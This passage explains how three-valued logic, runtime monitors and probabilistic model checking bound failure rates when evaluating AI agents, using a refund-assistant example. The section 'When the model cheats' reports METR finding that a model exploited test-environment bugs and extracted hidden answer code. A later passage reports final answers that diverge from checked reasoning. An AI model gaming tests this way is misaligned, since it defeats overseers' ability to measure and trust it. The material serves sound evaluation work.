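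If the values are ordered false, unknown, true, then "and" takes the lower of two values and "or" takes the higher. These are the same minimum and maximum rules used for grades, although "unknown" does not mean "half true".

Later evidence never reverses a definite verdict on a claim, provided the verdicts on its parts were right. Only two rows of the table give a definite result from an unknown part ("true or unknown" and "unknown and false"), and in both the result is the same whether the unknown turns out true or false. The same holds for larger claims because the same table applies at every step. If a judge withdraws a mistaken finding of a disclosure, however, the verdict on the whole claim can change.

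The table can also show which missing evidence is worth collecting. In *Few-shot Policy (de)composition in Conversational Question Answering*, Erwin, Axelrod and colleagues (2025) use a language model to split a written policy into yes/no questions and join them with "and", "or" and "not". A second model answers each question from what the user has said, or answers "maybe" if that leaves the question open. If the result for the whole formula is "maybe", the program removes the branches that are already settled and asks the user about one that remains, such as whether they need to repair or replace their main home.

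### What the tables miss

"The refund was above £50 or it was not" is true of every refund. But if the log doesn't show the amount, both halves are unknown, so the table makes the whole statement unknown. When A is unknown, the table also makes "A and not A" unknown instead of false. This happens because the table uses only the values of the two halves, not the fact that both concern the same amount.

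Suppose a refund is authorised if it is above £50 and a manager approved it, or if it is not above £50 and the customer has a receipt. The log shows the approval and the receipt but not the amount. The truth table gives "unknown", although the refund was authorised whatever the amount.

When parts of a compound claim are undecided, testers can fill them in every possible way and apply the classical rules each time. If the answer is always the same, it is correct, because one of those ways matches what really happened. If the answers differ, the known facts do not settle the claim.

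With k unknown parts there are 2^k completions to check, so 12 unknowns give 4,096 and 30 give more than a billion. Testers can often use the tables instead. The tables miss a verdict only if some part appears both with and without "not", as the amount does above, or if the parts are logically linked in some other way. Otherwise it is enough to check the most and least favourable completions, which the tables do. The tables therefore miss no verdict on the shop's conjunction of three separate parts.

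### Unknown capabilities in an agent's code

*ACaM* (Santra, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) applies Kleene's tables to what an AI agent's tools can do. The paper's program, also named ACaM, reads an agent's source code and fills in 19 properties for each component, such as whether the component may leak a secret. All but one of the properties take the value yes, no or unknown. Conventional program analysis settles what it can. A language model makes the judgements that depend on what the code is for, but it cannot overrule the program analysis.

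Their running example has two tools that are harmless separately, like the agents in Spera's theorem. One fetches news and stores its access token in memory that both tools share. The other sends the contents of that memory to a server that stores user preferences. For the second tool, ACaM records "may leak a secret" as "no, or yes if the news tool writes a secret into shared memory". Until the analysis settles that condition, the value is "no or unknown", which evaluates to unknown. When the analysis finds that the news tool does write its token there, the value becomes "no or yes", which evaluates to yes.

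The program repeats such updates until nothing changes. It must stop, because there are finitely many values and a settled one never changes. It then marks any condition still open as unknown. ACaM also marks code it can't resolve as unknown instead of safe, so a programmer who hides a dangerous function in obscure code does not get a verdict of safe.

ACaM reached a macro-F1 of 98.3% on 24 hand-labelled agents. (Macro-F1 is an accuracy score that weights rare and common categories equally.) Fourteen of these were variants of the other ten with added leaks, so the set is less varied than 24 unrelated agents would be. In 43 unmodified public agents, ACaM found 123 paths to code execution or exposed credentials. Santra and colleagues confirmed by hand that these paths exist and built working exploits for ten of ACaM's findings.

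A settled value can be wrong. In the example, the language model returns "no" for a leak when the news tool sends its token to the news service, because the service needs the token. If such a "no" is wrong, it can't be corrected later, because settled values never change.

### Runs that have not finished

A monitor that watches the assistant during a session has to judge it without knowing what comes next. Engineers often write the rules for such monitors in linear temporal logic (LTL), which has operators for "always", "eventually" and "until". A three-valued version, LTL3, handles unfinished runs. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, give its definition:

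- The verdict is true if every possible continuation of the run satisfies the rule.
- It is false if no continuation does.
- Otherwise it is undecided.

This applies the method of checking every completion to possible futures instead of missing facts. Definite verdicts are again permanent, because whatever happens next is one of the futures already checked.

Some rules can get only one of the definite verdicts, and others can get neither. "The assistant never pays an unauthorised refund" becomes false at the first such refund, but it can't become true while the run could continue, because the assistant might still pay one. "The assistant eventually tells the customer the outcome" can become true but not false. "The assistant eventually reports every refund" always stays undecided, because after any finite run the assistant could still report everything, or it could pay one more refund and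 never report it. A conjunction of the first two rules can be refuted during the run but never confirmed.

No table can compute these verdicts from the verdicts on the parts. Amjad and colleagues show this with two disjunctions, both evaluated before any state has been observed. "At some time a holds, or at some time a does not hold" must be true, because a either holds or does not hold in the first state. "At some time b holds, or at some time c does not hold" could turn out false. All four parts are undecided, so any table would have to give both disjunctions the same verdict.

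Earlier researchers had concluded that LTL3 could not be defined from the parts of a formula. Amjad and colleagues define it this way by assigning each part a set of runs instead of a single value. The set contains all runs, finished or not, that already guarantee the part. For "or", they merge the two sets and add every unfinished run whose continuations all end up in the merged set. This recovers the verdict on the first disjunction.

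Computing the exact verdict is PSPACE-complete, so no method is known that is fast in all cases. *A Counting Semantics for Monitoring LTL Specifications over Finite Traces* (2018) compares the exact method with a table-style evaluation, which takes polynomial time but cannot recognise statements that are true or false by logic alone.

LTL is defined over runs that continue forever, but a customer's session ends. If the session ended and the assistant never told the customer the outcome, the assistant broke the rule. If the log stopped before the assistant did so, while the session was still going, the verdict is undecided. The log therefore has to record whether the session ended.

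Gaps in the middle of a log cause a different problem, because an ordinary LTL monitor treats anything missing from the log as false, even if the monitor could not observe it. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) uses separate marks for "observed to be true" and "observed to be false". In one of its examples, an ordinary monitor wrongly reported one rule as satisfied and another as violated, while the monitor with separate marks left both undecided.

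### Separating no evidence from contradictory evidence

Kleene's "unknown" covers both a session that nobody examined and one on which two judges disagree. In 1977 the logician Nuel Belnap described a logic for computers that receive incomplete or conflicting information. It assigns each claim one of four values, depending on the evidence: true (only evidence for), false (only evidence against), a gap (neither) or a glut (both).

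The rules for compound claims treat evidence for a claim separately from evidence against it. There is evidence for "A and B" if there is evidence for both parts, and evidence against it if there is evidence against at least one. There is evidence for "A or B" if there is evidence for at least one part, and evidence against it if there is evidence against both. Evidence for "not A" is evidence against A, and evidence against "not A" is evidence for A.

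In classical logic a contradiction implies every statement, so two conflicting reports about one session would imply both that the assistant is safe and that it is unsafe. Belnap's logic is paraconsistent, which means that a contradiction affects only the claims that depend on it.

Belnap's values are less permanent than Kleene's, because new evidence against a true claim turns it into a glut. They can also make a disjunction look better supported than it is. Suppose the evidence on the shop's automatic filter is contradictory and nobody has tested the human approver. The claim that at least one of the two safeguards works then comes out as true even though its only support is a contested test of the filter, because Belnap's rules require only some evidence for the claim and no evidence that both safeguards fail.

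The shop can avoid this by treating both gaps and gluts as unknown when it computes the verdict with Kleene's tables. The distinction is still useful for deciding what to do next, since the shop needs to gather more evidence for a gap and check the existing evidence for a glut.

### Asking a judge both questions

A language-model judge usually has to label a claim true or false. Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026), in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, instead ask it separately whether it can verify the claim and whether it can refute it. They ask each question several times and take the majority answer. The verdict is true if the judge can only verify the claim, false if it can only refute it, and an abstention if it can do both or neither.

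The evaluation used six language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and two sets of 400 questions with proposed answers, half of them correct. Compared with a single true-or-false question, the two-sided method raised macro-F1 by an average of 0.062. Coverage, the share of items on which the judge reached a decision, fell from 100% to about 54%. The method also used about twice as many tokens and took nearly three times as long.

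The gain is hard to interpret because the two scores cover different items. The one-sided judge had to answer every item, while the two-sided judge was scored only on the items it decided. Any judge that can skip hard items should do better on the rest. A fairer comparison would use a one-sided judge that abstains equally often, for example when its repeated answers disagree.

On one of the test sets, the stronger models could both verify and refute 30% of the answers (gluts) and could do neither for 11% (gaps). These rates depended heavily on which model was the judge. In one comparison on the other set, GPT models produced gluts 59% of the time and hardly any gaps, while Claude models produced gluts 20% of the time and gaps 30%. A glut may therefore reflect how the judge model tends to answer more than any real conflict in the evidence.

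Allen and colleagues then connected the judge to a program that uses a paraconsistent logic, and tested the combination on medication safety. They wrote 28 rules about classes of drugs, some deliberately wrong, such as a rule that benzodiazepines are not addictive. From these rules and 200 facts about individual drugs, the program derived 712 further statements, which GPT-4o checked.

The program reported 92 gluts, in which a rule supported a statement and the judge refuted it. These included the statements about all 25 opioids that a false rule had classed as non-addictive. There were also two gaps. The judge could neither verify nor refute the statement that aspirin is safe for the heart, which is reasonable because low doses protect some patients and cause bleeding in others. Despite these contradictions, the program could still reason about the remaining drugs, whereas in classical logic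 a single contradiction would have made every statement provable.

This test shows that the method can find planted errors, but the errors were blatant and on well-known topics. The paper also proves that the reasoning remains sound when a language model supplies the basic facts, but this does not establish that the model's answers are right.

The logic also includes a value for unusable answers, such as those lost to a timeout, though none occurred in the experiment's 14,400 evaluations. The value comes from weak Kleene logic, in which one undefined part makes the whole compound undefined, even if another part is false. In a safety test, a timeout on one part could then hide a proven failure on another, so Kleene's strong tables are the better choice.

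### Worst-case bounds on failure rates

Suppose the shop runs 300 sessions to test its 1% limit on disclosures. The judge finds no failures but leaves 12 sessions undecided. In general, with k failures and u undecided sessions out of n,

k/n ≤ share of sessions that failed ≤ (k + u)/n.

Here the share lies between 0 and 4% (12 of 300). This range describes only the 300 sessions. To draw any conclusion about the assistant's failure rate, the testers also need the binomial bound for failure counts, and the result depends on how they treat those 12 sessions.

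| Treatment of the 12 undecided sessions | Failures | Sessions | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as clean | 0 | 300 | 0.99% |
| Drop them | 0 | 288 | 1.03% |
| Count them as failures | 12 | 300 | 6.4% |

The result supports the 1% limit only if the testers count all 12 undecided sessions as clean, which they have no evidence for. If they drop those sessions or count them as failures, the result doesn't establish the claim. It doesn't refute the claim either, because the assistant may have behaved perfectly in all 300 sessions.

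Dropping undecided sessions is valid only if they fail no more often than the others, which may well be false. If the payment system tends to crash when the assistant pays a refund twice, the sessions with broken logs are the most likely to contain a failure. Running 12 new sessions to replace the undecided ones has the same problem, because it also removes those sessions from the count.

Counting undecided sessions as failures needs no such assumption. Every session that failed is among those the testers marked as failed or undecided, so an upper bound on the combined rate is also an upper bound on the failure rate. But if 4% of sessions always end undecided, this bound stays near or above 4% no matter how many sessions the testers run. To reduce it, they need better logs or another way to settle the undecided cases, such as searching the sent messages for other customers' data.

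For a claim about several kinds of failure, the testers should apply Kleene's tables to each session before counting. Suppose the payment log is missing in 12 of 300 sessions, and the assistant disclosed data in 3 of those 12. Those 3 sessions contain a failure whatever happened to the payments. If the other 288 sessions contain no failures, there are 3 failures and 9 undecided sessions, so between 1% and 4% of the sessions contain a failure. Testers who drop every session with an incomplete log would report no failures in 288 sessions.

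### When the model cheats

Invalid runs can change a result far more than 12 missing logs do. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time. Length here means the time a human would need, not how long the model can keep running (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

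The model often cheated, which in METR's definition means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. The estimate depended on how METR scored those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
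|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Discarding the attempts is less neutral than it looks, because it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. The higher figures are also extrapolations, because the longest of the suite's more than 100 tasks take a human about a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. METR considers none of the three estimates robust.

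The cautious way to treat cheating depends on the claim. Counting cheating as failure avoids overstating what the model can do. A safety claim that a model is too weak to be dangerous must instead avoid understating its abilities, because a model that took a shortcut might also have been able to solve the task without cheating. Suppose a developer claims that the model's time horizon is below 50 hours. The estimate from METR's standard method is below this limit, but the other two estimates are above it, so the claim remains undecided.

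The same runs show that the model cheated, but not whether it could have done the tasks honestly. If a developer claimed that the model "is not capable of long tasks and does not exploit faults in its tests", the second part would be false. By Kleene's table, the whole claim would then be false, even though the first part is undecided.

METR still reached a conclusion about the model's abilities, relying instead on benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It believed that the model was not far beyond the best competing models at software and research tasks, and judged that the model would not make fully automated AI research possible.

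### Refusing to score unsupported comparisons

Testers can also set rules in advance for when they will refuse to give a score. In *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, Zhu and Chang (2026) propose such a protocol for systems whose own decisions determine what testers see. A system that never enters some situation leaves no evidence about how it would behave there, so a fault in that behavior can go unnoticed.

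The protocol was tested on a simulated decision-making system with 24 components under three levels of demand, which gives 72 combinations to evaluate. The evaluator looks for faults by comparing current behaviour with a clean reference in 15 matching batches of data. It scores a combination only if at least 14 of the 15 batches have enough data for both the reference and the current system. Checking the two separately could let through a combination that fails this requirement. If the reference lacks data in one batch and the current system lacks data in another, each has 14 usable batches, but only 13 can be compared.

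Of the 72 combinations, 55 had enough reference data, and 54 of those also had enough current data. The evaluator abstained on the other 18. To measure false alarms, which they call false admissions, Zhu and Chang ran the evaluator on components without faults. It reported a stable fault signal in none of the 20 components it could assess. The 95% upper bound on the false-alarm rate is 13.9%, below the 20% limit they had fixed beforehand, though that limit is much looser than the shop's 1%.

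The protocol separately reports whether the test ran as planned, whether the false-alarm bound met its limit, how much of the system the evaluator could assess, and whether each scientific hypothesis passed, failed or could not be estimated. It gives no overall pass or fail, so a good result on one question cannot hide a bad or missing result on another. The shop could keep similar labels for its three limits and still compute the verdict on the whole claim with Kleene's table, but it could not work out the three labels from a single "fail".

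A separate detector raises an alarm when current data no longer resemble the reference data, which came from the middle of three levels of demand. On data without any planted fault, it raised no alarms in the 15 batches from that level, but it raised alarms in 29 of the 30 batches from the other two levels. Conditions had changed at those levels, so the overall alarm rate of 64% is not a false-alarm rate. Zhu and Chang treat such an alarm as a signal to rebuild the reference (the "refresh" in the title), not as evidence of a fault. Their test of this step reused the old reference data, so it could not show that rebuilding helps.

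These results all come from one simulator, and Zhu and Chang warn against copying their thresholds to other systems. They also note that abstentions may concentrate on rarely used components. In the shop, those could be the gift-card refunds. Someone reading a report that gives only the overall share of undecided sessions could not tell that nobody had tested them.

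## Probabilities computed from the model

So far, testers have learned about the refund assistant by running it and judging what it did. Engineers with a mathematical model of the assistant can instead compute how likely it is to fail, as in the earlier example of the skipped identity check. This is a form of formal verification, which shows by proof or exhaustive calculation that a system meets a precisely stated requirement. For systems that behave partly at random, engineers use probabilistic model checking, in which a program called a model checker computes from the model the probability that the requirement holds.

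### A session as a Markov chain

The usual model is a discrete-time Markov chain, which has a set of states, including a starting state, and a probability for each step from one state to the next. The probabilities of the steps out of a state add up to 1 and depend only on that state, not on how the system reached it. Labels such as "disclosure" mark the states where something of interest is true.

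Suppose a session has at most 10 turns. In each turn, the assistant discloses another customer's data with probability 0.001, pays an unauthorised refund with probability 0.001, and otherwise carries on. The session stops at the first failure. This chain has 13 states, 11 for the number of turns left (10 down to 0) and 2 for the kinds of failure.

To find the probability of a disclosure, we start at the end. Let d(t) be that probability with t turns left, so d(0) = 0. With more turns left, the assistant either discloses data now or gets through the turn and faces the rest:

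d(t) = 0.001 + 0.998 × d(t − 1)

This gives d(1) = 0.001, d(2) = 0.001998 and d(10) = 0.0099. A session therefore avoids a disclosure with probability 0.9901, and the same calculation gives 0.9901 for unauthorised refunds. It avoids both only if all 10 turns go well, which has probability 0.998^10, or 0.9802.

The assistant therefore meets the shop's requirements if it must avoid each failure with a probability of at least 0.99, but not if the probability that neither failure occurs must be at least 0.99. That probability is as low as the conjunction bounds allow (0.9901 + 0.9901 − 1), because a session stops at its first failure and so can never contain both.

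### Writing the requirement down

Model checkers need the requirement in a formal language, and a common one is probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL). A basic PCTL statement has the form P≥p(…), where the brackets describe a run of the system and p is the lowest acceptable probability. The description uses operators such as F ("eventually"), G ("always") and U ("until"), together with ¬ for "not" and ∧ for "and". Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, gives the example of a robot that must reach a goal without a collision:

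P≥0.99(¬collision U goal)

A robot that stands still forever never collides, but it violates this requirement, because "until" demands that the robot actually reaches the goal.

With D for a disclosure and R for an unauthorised refund, the shop's two possible requirements are

P≥0.99(G ¬D) ∧ P≥0.99(G ¬R)

and

P≥0.99(G (¬D ∧ ¬R)).

The two formulas differ in whether "and" stands outside or inside the probability. A PCTL statement with a threshold is either true or false of a given chain, so the model checker can combine the two halves of the upper formula with the classical rule for "and". For the lower formula, it marks the states for either failure as bad and computes the probability of never reaching one. In the 10-turn chain, the upper formula is true and the lower one is false.

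PCTL cannot directly express every conjunction inside a probability. Suppose the assistant must at some point tell the customer the outcome and at some point send a receipt. These events may happen at different times, but "eventually" in PCTL requires a single state that satisfies the whole condition. Engineers solve this by recording in each state which events have already happened, then computing the probability of reaching a state where both are recorded. This makes the chain larger, since each extra event can double the number of states.

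### Checking an agent's decisions

An agent's surroundings are often easier to describe than the agent. A Markov decision process describes a task in which the agent picks an action in each state, and the state and action together determine the probabilities of the next state. Once we know which action the agent picks in every state, the process becomes a Markov chain, in which the current state alone determines those probabilities.

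Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, use this to check language models that act as agents. Their program builds the chain as follows:

1. It describes the current state to the model in a prompt and asks for an action.
2. It extracts the action from the answer, or uses a default action if the answer is unusable.
3. It adds every state that could follow from that action.
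4. It repeats this for each new state until no new ones appear.

The model checker Storm then computes the probability on the finished chain. The program leaves nothing out and needs access only to the AI model's prompts and answers. The AI model must always give the same answer to the same prompt, so the researchers fixed its random seed.

In one task, the agent crosses a frozen lake of 16 squares and slips sideways two times out of three. Four of the five small language models had a probability between 0.96 and 0.98 of falling into the water, compared with 0.18 for an agent trained specifically for the task. The fifth model, Mistral 7B, had a probability of 0, but it never reached the goal, because its chain had only four states and the shortest route takes seven squares. The counts are consistent with an agent that always tries to move up from the top row and keeps bumping into the edge.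 Mistral 7B therefore meets the requirement "never falls in" but fails the conjunction "never falls in and reaches the goal".

These results apply to the whole combination of prompt wording, model, seed and default action. The agents are memoryless, meaning they choose an action from the current state alone. The refund assistant remembers what the customer said earlier, so each state would have to contain the entire conversation, and there are far too many possible conversations to list. The largest chain in the study had 691 states, and one model did not finish the same task within five hours.

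Exact checking is still useful for small systems, because good average performance does not guarantee that a requirement holds. Gross had language models write the weights of small neural networks that control simulated vehicles and other agents, then checked the networks with the model checker Storm. In one run, edits raised a network's agreement with the best actions to 98.4% but made it break a rule about keeping a fuel reserve. After one round of feedback from Storm, the network followed the rule again.

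### Text generation as a chain

Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws a token according to these probabilities and adds it to the text. If we take the text so far as the state, the process is a Markov chain. Since the text only grows, the chain never returns to an earlier state and has the shape of a tree. The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

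In principle, a program could follow every branch, check every reply and add up the probabilities of the bad ones. But a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows more than 10^25 five-token replies. All the methods below therefore explore only part of the tree, and what they prove depends on how they treat the rest.

*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) presents LLMCHECKER, a program that cuts the tree of possible texts by a fixed rule. At each step it keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to at least a chosen share α, but never more than k tokens. For example, if α is 0.8 and the leading tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.15, it keeps these three and sends the remaining 0.15 to a final state that stands for all other texts. Storm then computes the requested probability on the cut tree.

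The result is exact for the cut tree but can be far off for the model. Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) point out in *Refusal Is Not Robustness* that keeping a share α of the probability at each of L steps guarantees only that the tree retains a share α^L of the total. With α = 0.8 and L = 5, that share is 0.33. The guarantee fails if the limit of k tokens takes effect first.

One experiment used these settings to find out how often Mistral 7B continues "The player won because" with male-leaning terms. The chain had about 255,000 states, took 13 hours to build and check, and gave a probability of 0.0365. But the cut may have removed up to two thirds of the probability, so the true figure could be as high as 0.71, or higher if the 15-token limit took effect. In a smaller comparison over two tokens, a chain of 499 states gave 0.004 and one of 9,637 states gave 0.005.

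LLMCHECKER can compute the probability of a conjunction. To test for copied text, Gross and colleagues gave two models the opening words of the novel *Lolita* and computed the probability that each would reach a state in which the text was five tokens longer and more than 90% similar to the original. The probability was 0.06 for Gemma 2B and 0.33 for Gemma 7B, again for the cut tree.

### Counting the unexplored part

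A cut tree can give a valid bound on the model itself if the program keeps track of the probability it cut off. Each reply that the tree still contains has its original probability, so the bad replies found so far give a lower bound. In the worst case every text in the unexplored part is bad too, which gives an upper bound:

bad replies found ≤ true failure probability ≤ bad replies found + unexplored part

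The bounds are similar to those for test sessions with undecided verdicts, with the unexplored part treated like the undecided sessions. However, these bounds apply to the model's actual failure probability on that prompt and have no sampling error.

In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026) prove a theorem of this form. If a partial text already breaks a rule and no continuation can repair the violation, its probability need not count as unexplored. If the interval is too wide, their program goes back and explores the cut branches that held the most probability. The theorem also shows that finding no bad reply in a cut tree does not prove there are none, since the failure probability may be as large as the total unexplored probability.

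The method was tested on a very small language model that plans manufacturing steps for machine parts. One version, trained on 15% of the data, was right on every test part when it always chose the most probable token. But it assigned more than 9% of its probability to other plans, which can appear when tokens are sampled at random. Kapoor and colleagues found a similar gap in chat models. Four models that refused every harmful test request differed by up to a hundredfold in the computed probability of a harmful reply.

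### BEAVER

A program can narrow the interval faster by exploring the most probable texts first. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) do this in *BEAVER*, which is also the name of their verifier. It starts with the empty reply, for which the probability of a clean reply lies somewhere between 0 and 1. It then repeats two steps:

1. It picks the most probable text that it has not yet settled.
2. If the text is a complete reply, an automatic check labels it clean or bad. If it is incomplete, the language model computes the probabilities of all possible next tokens, and each longer text joins the list.

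The lower bound is the total probability of the clean replies, and the upper bound is 1 minus the total probability of the bad ones. Both bounds are valid after every step, so users can stop at any point. Running the language model takes the most computation. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other order settles every text above a chosen probability with fewer runs, provided that each run extends one text.

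In the paper's toy example, a model answers a request to list files, and the check forbids commands that delete files or change permissions. After eight runs, clean replies account for 58% of the probability, bad replies account for 9%, and 33% is unsettled, so the probability of a clean reply is between 0.58 and 0.91. A forbidden command at the start makes the whole reply bad here, whatever follows. If the program uses this fact, it needs three fewer runs and the upper bound falls to 0.83.

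The experiments covered five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. The three tasks, with 300 prompts each, tested for leaked email addresses, insecure code and toxic language. The prompts came with instructions meant to provoke failures. BEAVER classified a prompt as risky if it could prove that the probability of a clean reply was below 0.9, safe if it could prove that the probability was at least 0.9, and open if it could prove neither.

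The model that looked safest varied by task. Qwen3-4B had the fewest risky prompts for toxic language (54), but it had 103 for insecure code, compared with 97 for the larger Qwen3-30B. Averaging the results for a claim that joins the three parts with "and" would hide this difference.

For insecure code, 46% of the model-prompt combinations remained undecided and only 14% were safe. The label "safe" is also generous, since it allows one reply in ten to fail. Supporting the shop's 1% limit would require reducing the undecided probability to below 1%. In the toxicity task, it still averaged between 21 and 39 percentage points, depending on the model.

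Longer replies make this much harder. Keeping 99% of the probability at every step guarantees 72% of the total after 32 tokens, the length of the longest replies in these experiments, but less than 1% after 500 tokens. A refund session can easily exceed 500 tokens.

### Lower bounds only

A developer who only wants to show that a model can fail does not need the upper bound. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, search for harmful replies and add up their probabilities. The model can produce every reply they find, so the sum is a lower bound on the true probability of harm. The bound holds however the search chooses its branches, though a poor search makes it weaker.

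With a budget of 1,000 tokens, ordinary sampling found no harmful replies, so its lower bound was zero. The search usually found some and proved lower bounds above zero, the largest around one in a million. A bound above zero refutes the claim that a model never produces a certain kind of reply, but bounds this small cannot settle whether the model exceeds a limit of 1%. The method also cannot show that a model is safe, because it treats everything it has not explored as harmless.

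The same asymmetry holds for a conjunction. A session that violates one part violates the conjunction, so a lower bound on the probability of one kind of failure is also a lower bound on the probability of any failure. A developer with such a bound for every part can use the bounds to refute a compound claim but not to establish it.

The table compares the five methods.

| Method | What the result is exact or valid for | What happens to the unexplored part | Access needed | Largest cases |
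|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gross and colleagues, decisions | The whole chain | Nothing is left out | Prompts and answers, plus a model of the task | About 8 billion parameters, 691 states |
| Gross and colleagues, text | The cut tree only | Missing from the result | Token probabilities | 7 billion parameters, 10 tokens |
| Spieker and colleagues | The language model, as an interval | Included in the upper bound | Token probabilities | A molecule generator whose vocabulary is about 50 times as large as the manufacturing model's 53 tokens |
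| Wadhwa and colleagues | The language model, as an interval | Included in the upper bound | Token probabilities | 70 billion parameters, 32 tokens |
| Nazeri and colleagues | The language model, as a lower bound on harm | Treated as harmless | The model's weights | About 14 billion parameters, 128 tokens |

Most companies that use a commercial model over the internet see only its answers, so they cannot run the methods that need token probabilities or weights. The model's developer can run them.

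### One tree for all the parts

Each finished branch of the tree is a complete reply, so a program can check it for every kind of failure at once. This gives a tighter bound for a conjunction than separate runs do. Suppose that, for one prompt, 95% of the probability belongs to replies without any failure, 1% to replies with a disclosure, another 1% to replies that promise an unauthorised refund, and 3% to unexplored branches. Then at most 5% of replies contain a failure.

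If the shop's engineers had only the separate results, they would know that at most 4% of replies contain a disclosure and at most 4% wrongly promise a refund. Adding these limits gives 8%, which counts the unexplored 3% twice. For a claim with ten parts, the sum would count it ten times.

### Assume-guarantee reasoning

Real systems have several components, and their states multiply. Two components with 1,000 states each can have a million joint states, which may be too many to check. Assume-guarantee reasoning avoids the joint model by verifying each component separately, under a stated assumption about the others:

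1. Component A meets its guarantee whenever its surroundings satisfy assumption X.
2. Component B satisfies X.
3. Therefore A and B together meet A's guarantee.

Suppose the shop has a separate login service that confirms who the customer is. Engineers show that it identifies the customer correctly in at least 99.5% of sessions. They also show that, when the identification is correct, the assistant discloses another customer's data in at most 0.4% of sessions. In the worst case, every session with a wrong identification leads to a disclosure, so the overall rate is at most 0.5% + 0.4% = 0.9%. The engineers have shown that the system meets the shop's limit without building a model of both components together.

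When the claims in a conjunction share an assumption, its failure rate needs to be counted only once. Suppose that, when the login is right, the assistant also pays unauthorised refunds in at most 0.3% of sessions. The share of sessions with either failure is then at most 0.5% + 0.4% + 0.3% = 1.2%. Adding the separate limits for the two failures would give 0.9% + 0.8% = 1.7%, because the shared 0.5% would be counted twice.

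The method would have exposed the problem with the shop's records agent and mail agent, which were each safe alone but could leak data together. The records agent keeps one customer's data from other customers only on the assumption that nobody forwards what it reads. The mail agent does not guarantee this, so step 2 fails.

Engineers have to avoid circular arguments. Showing that the assistant is safe if the payment filter is safe, and that the filter is safe if the assistant is, doesn't rule out that both are unsafe. The argument works if both start out safe and each stays safe for one more time step as long as the other has been safe up to then.

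Some language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but the answer may not follow the reasoning, even if a reviewer has checked it. Wadhwa and colleagues tested this on two such models, using cases where the code drafted in the reasoning passed the security check. In 22% of these cases for one model and 49% for the other, BEAVER proved that the final answer had more than a 10% chance of failing the same check.

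### Statistical model checking

When a chain is too large to explore, a program can draw random runs from it, check each run against the formal requirement and count the violations. Spieker and colleagues mention two established tools for this, UPPAAL SMC and Plasma. The method needs only the ability to run the system or its model, and the number of runs it takes does not depend on the number of states. To estimate a probability to within ε, with an error risk of δ, it is enough to draw

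n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

runs. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 5%, this is 18,445 runs, whether the chain has 13 states or more than anyone could list. For ε = 0.001, it is about 1.8 million. A simulated shop can provide that many sessions, but the results are then only as good as the simulation.

Often the shop only needs to know whether the rate is above or below its limit, and a sequential test usually settles that with fewer runs. The testers choose one rate on each side of the limit, say 0.5% and 1.5%, and after each run they compute how many times more probable the results so far are under one rate than under the other. They stop as soon as this ratio reaches 19 in favour of either rate, which keeps the risk of error at about 5% if the true rate does not lie between the two. If there are no failures, the test ends in favour of the lower rate after 292 runs. Each failure adds about 109 clean runs to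 that, and three failures in the first 37 runs end the test in favour of the higher rate. Extending an ordinary test after a failure raises its risk of error, but continuing this one does not, because the rule for when to stop is set in advance.

Conjunctions work as they do with ordinary failure counts. If the "and" is inside the probability, the program counts the runs with at least one failure. If it is outside, the program requires every part to pass its own test.

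The BEAVER results understate how well sampling can compete with exact methods. On toxic language, BEAVER proved 7.6 times as many prompts risky as a sampling method did, and on insecure code 1.2 times as many. But that sampling method also had to prove with certainty that a prompt was risky, by adding up the probabilities of the different replies it drew. A statistical test with a small chance of error needs far less evidence.

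For Gemma-3-12B, BEAVER's bounds put the average probability of a toxic reply between 68% and 97%. Sampling ten replies of up to 32 tokens takes at most 320 runs of the model, while BEAVER needed 595 on average. If a prompt gets a toxic reply 70% of the time, near the lower end of that range, five or more of the ten replies would almost certainly be toxic (probability 0.95). If the true rate were only 10%, the probability of this would be 0.0016. For the shop's limit of 1%, 299 clean replies are enough to show that the limit is met, at the usual 5% risk of error, whereas BEAVER's interval would still be much too wide. BEAVER's main advantage is that its bounds cannot be wrong because of an unlucky sample.

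### The formal property and the safety claim

The main objection to all these methods is that their proofs cover only a formally defined property and a fixed set of prompts or a modelled environment, whereas the shop's safety claim is about what replies mean and what happens with real customers.

In BEAVER's privacy task, a reply counts as a leak if it contains one of 3,294 email addresses from a public collection. A reply that gives someone's phone number or spells out an email address in words passes this check. Checks can also be too strict. In several experiments by Nazeri and colleagues, a reply counted as harmful if it contained a word from a short list, so a warning that used one of those words would also count as harmful.

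Wadhwa and colleagues answer that nobody has a complete formal definition of harm, so every evaluation has to settle for a check that a program can run. They argue that benchmarks use the same checks, and that if the checks are unreliable, "all benchmarking is unreliable". This is a fair defence against anyone who prefers a benchmark with the same check. It is weaker against ordinary testing, because people can read 300 sampled replies and judge what they mean, but cannot read every branch of a tree.

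The shop can correct for leaks that the check misses by dividing the computed limit by the check's sensitivity, as it would for a judge. The result is then only an estimate, even though the computed limit is certain, because the sensitivity is estimated from a sample.

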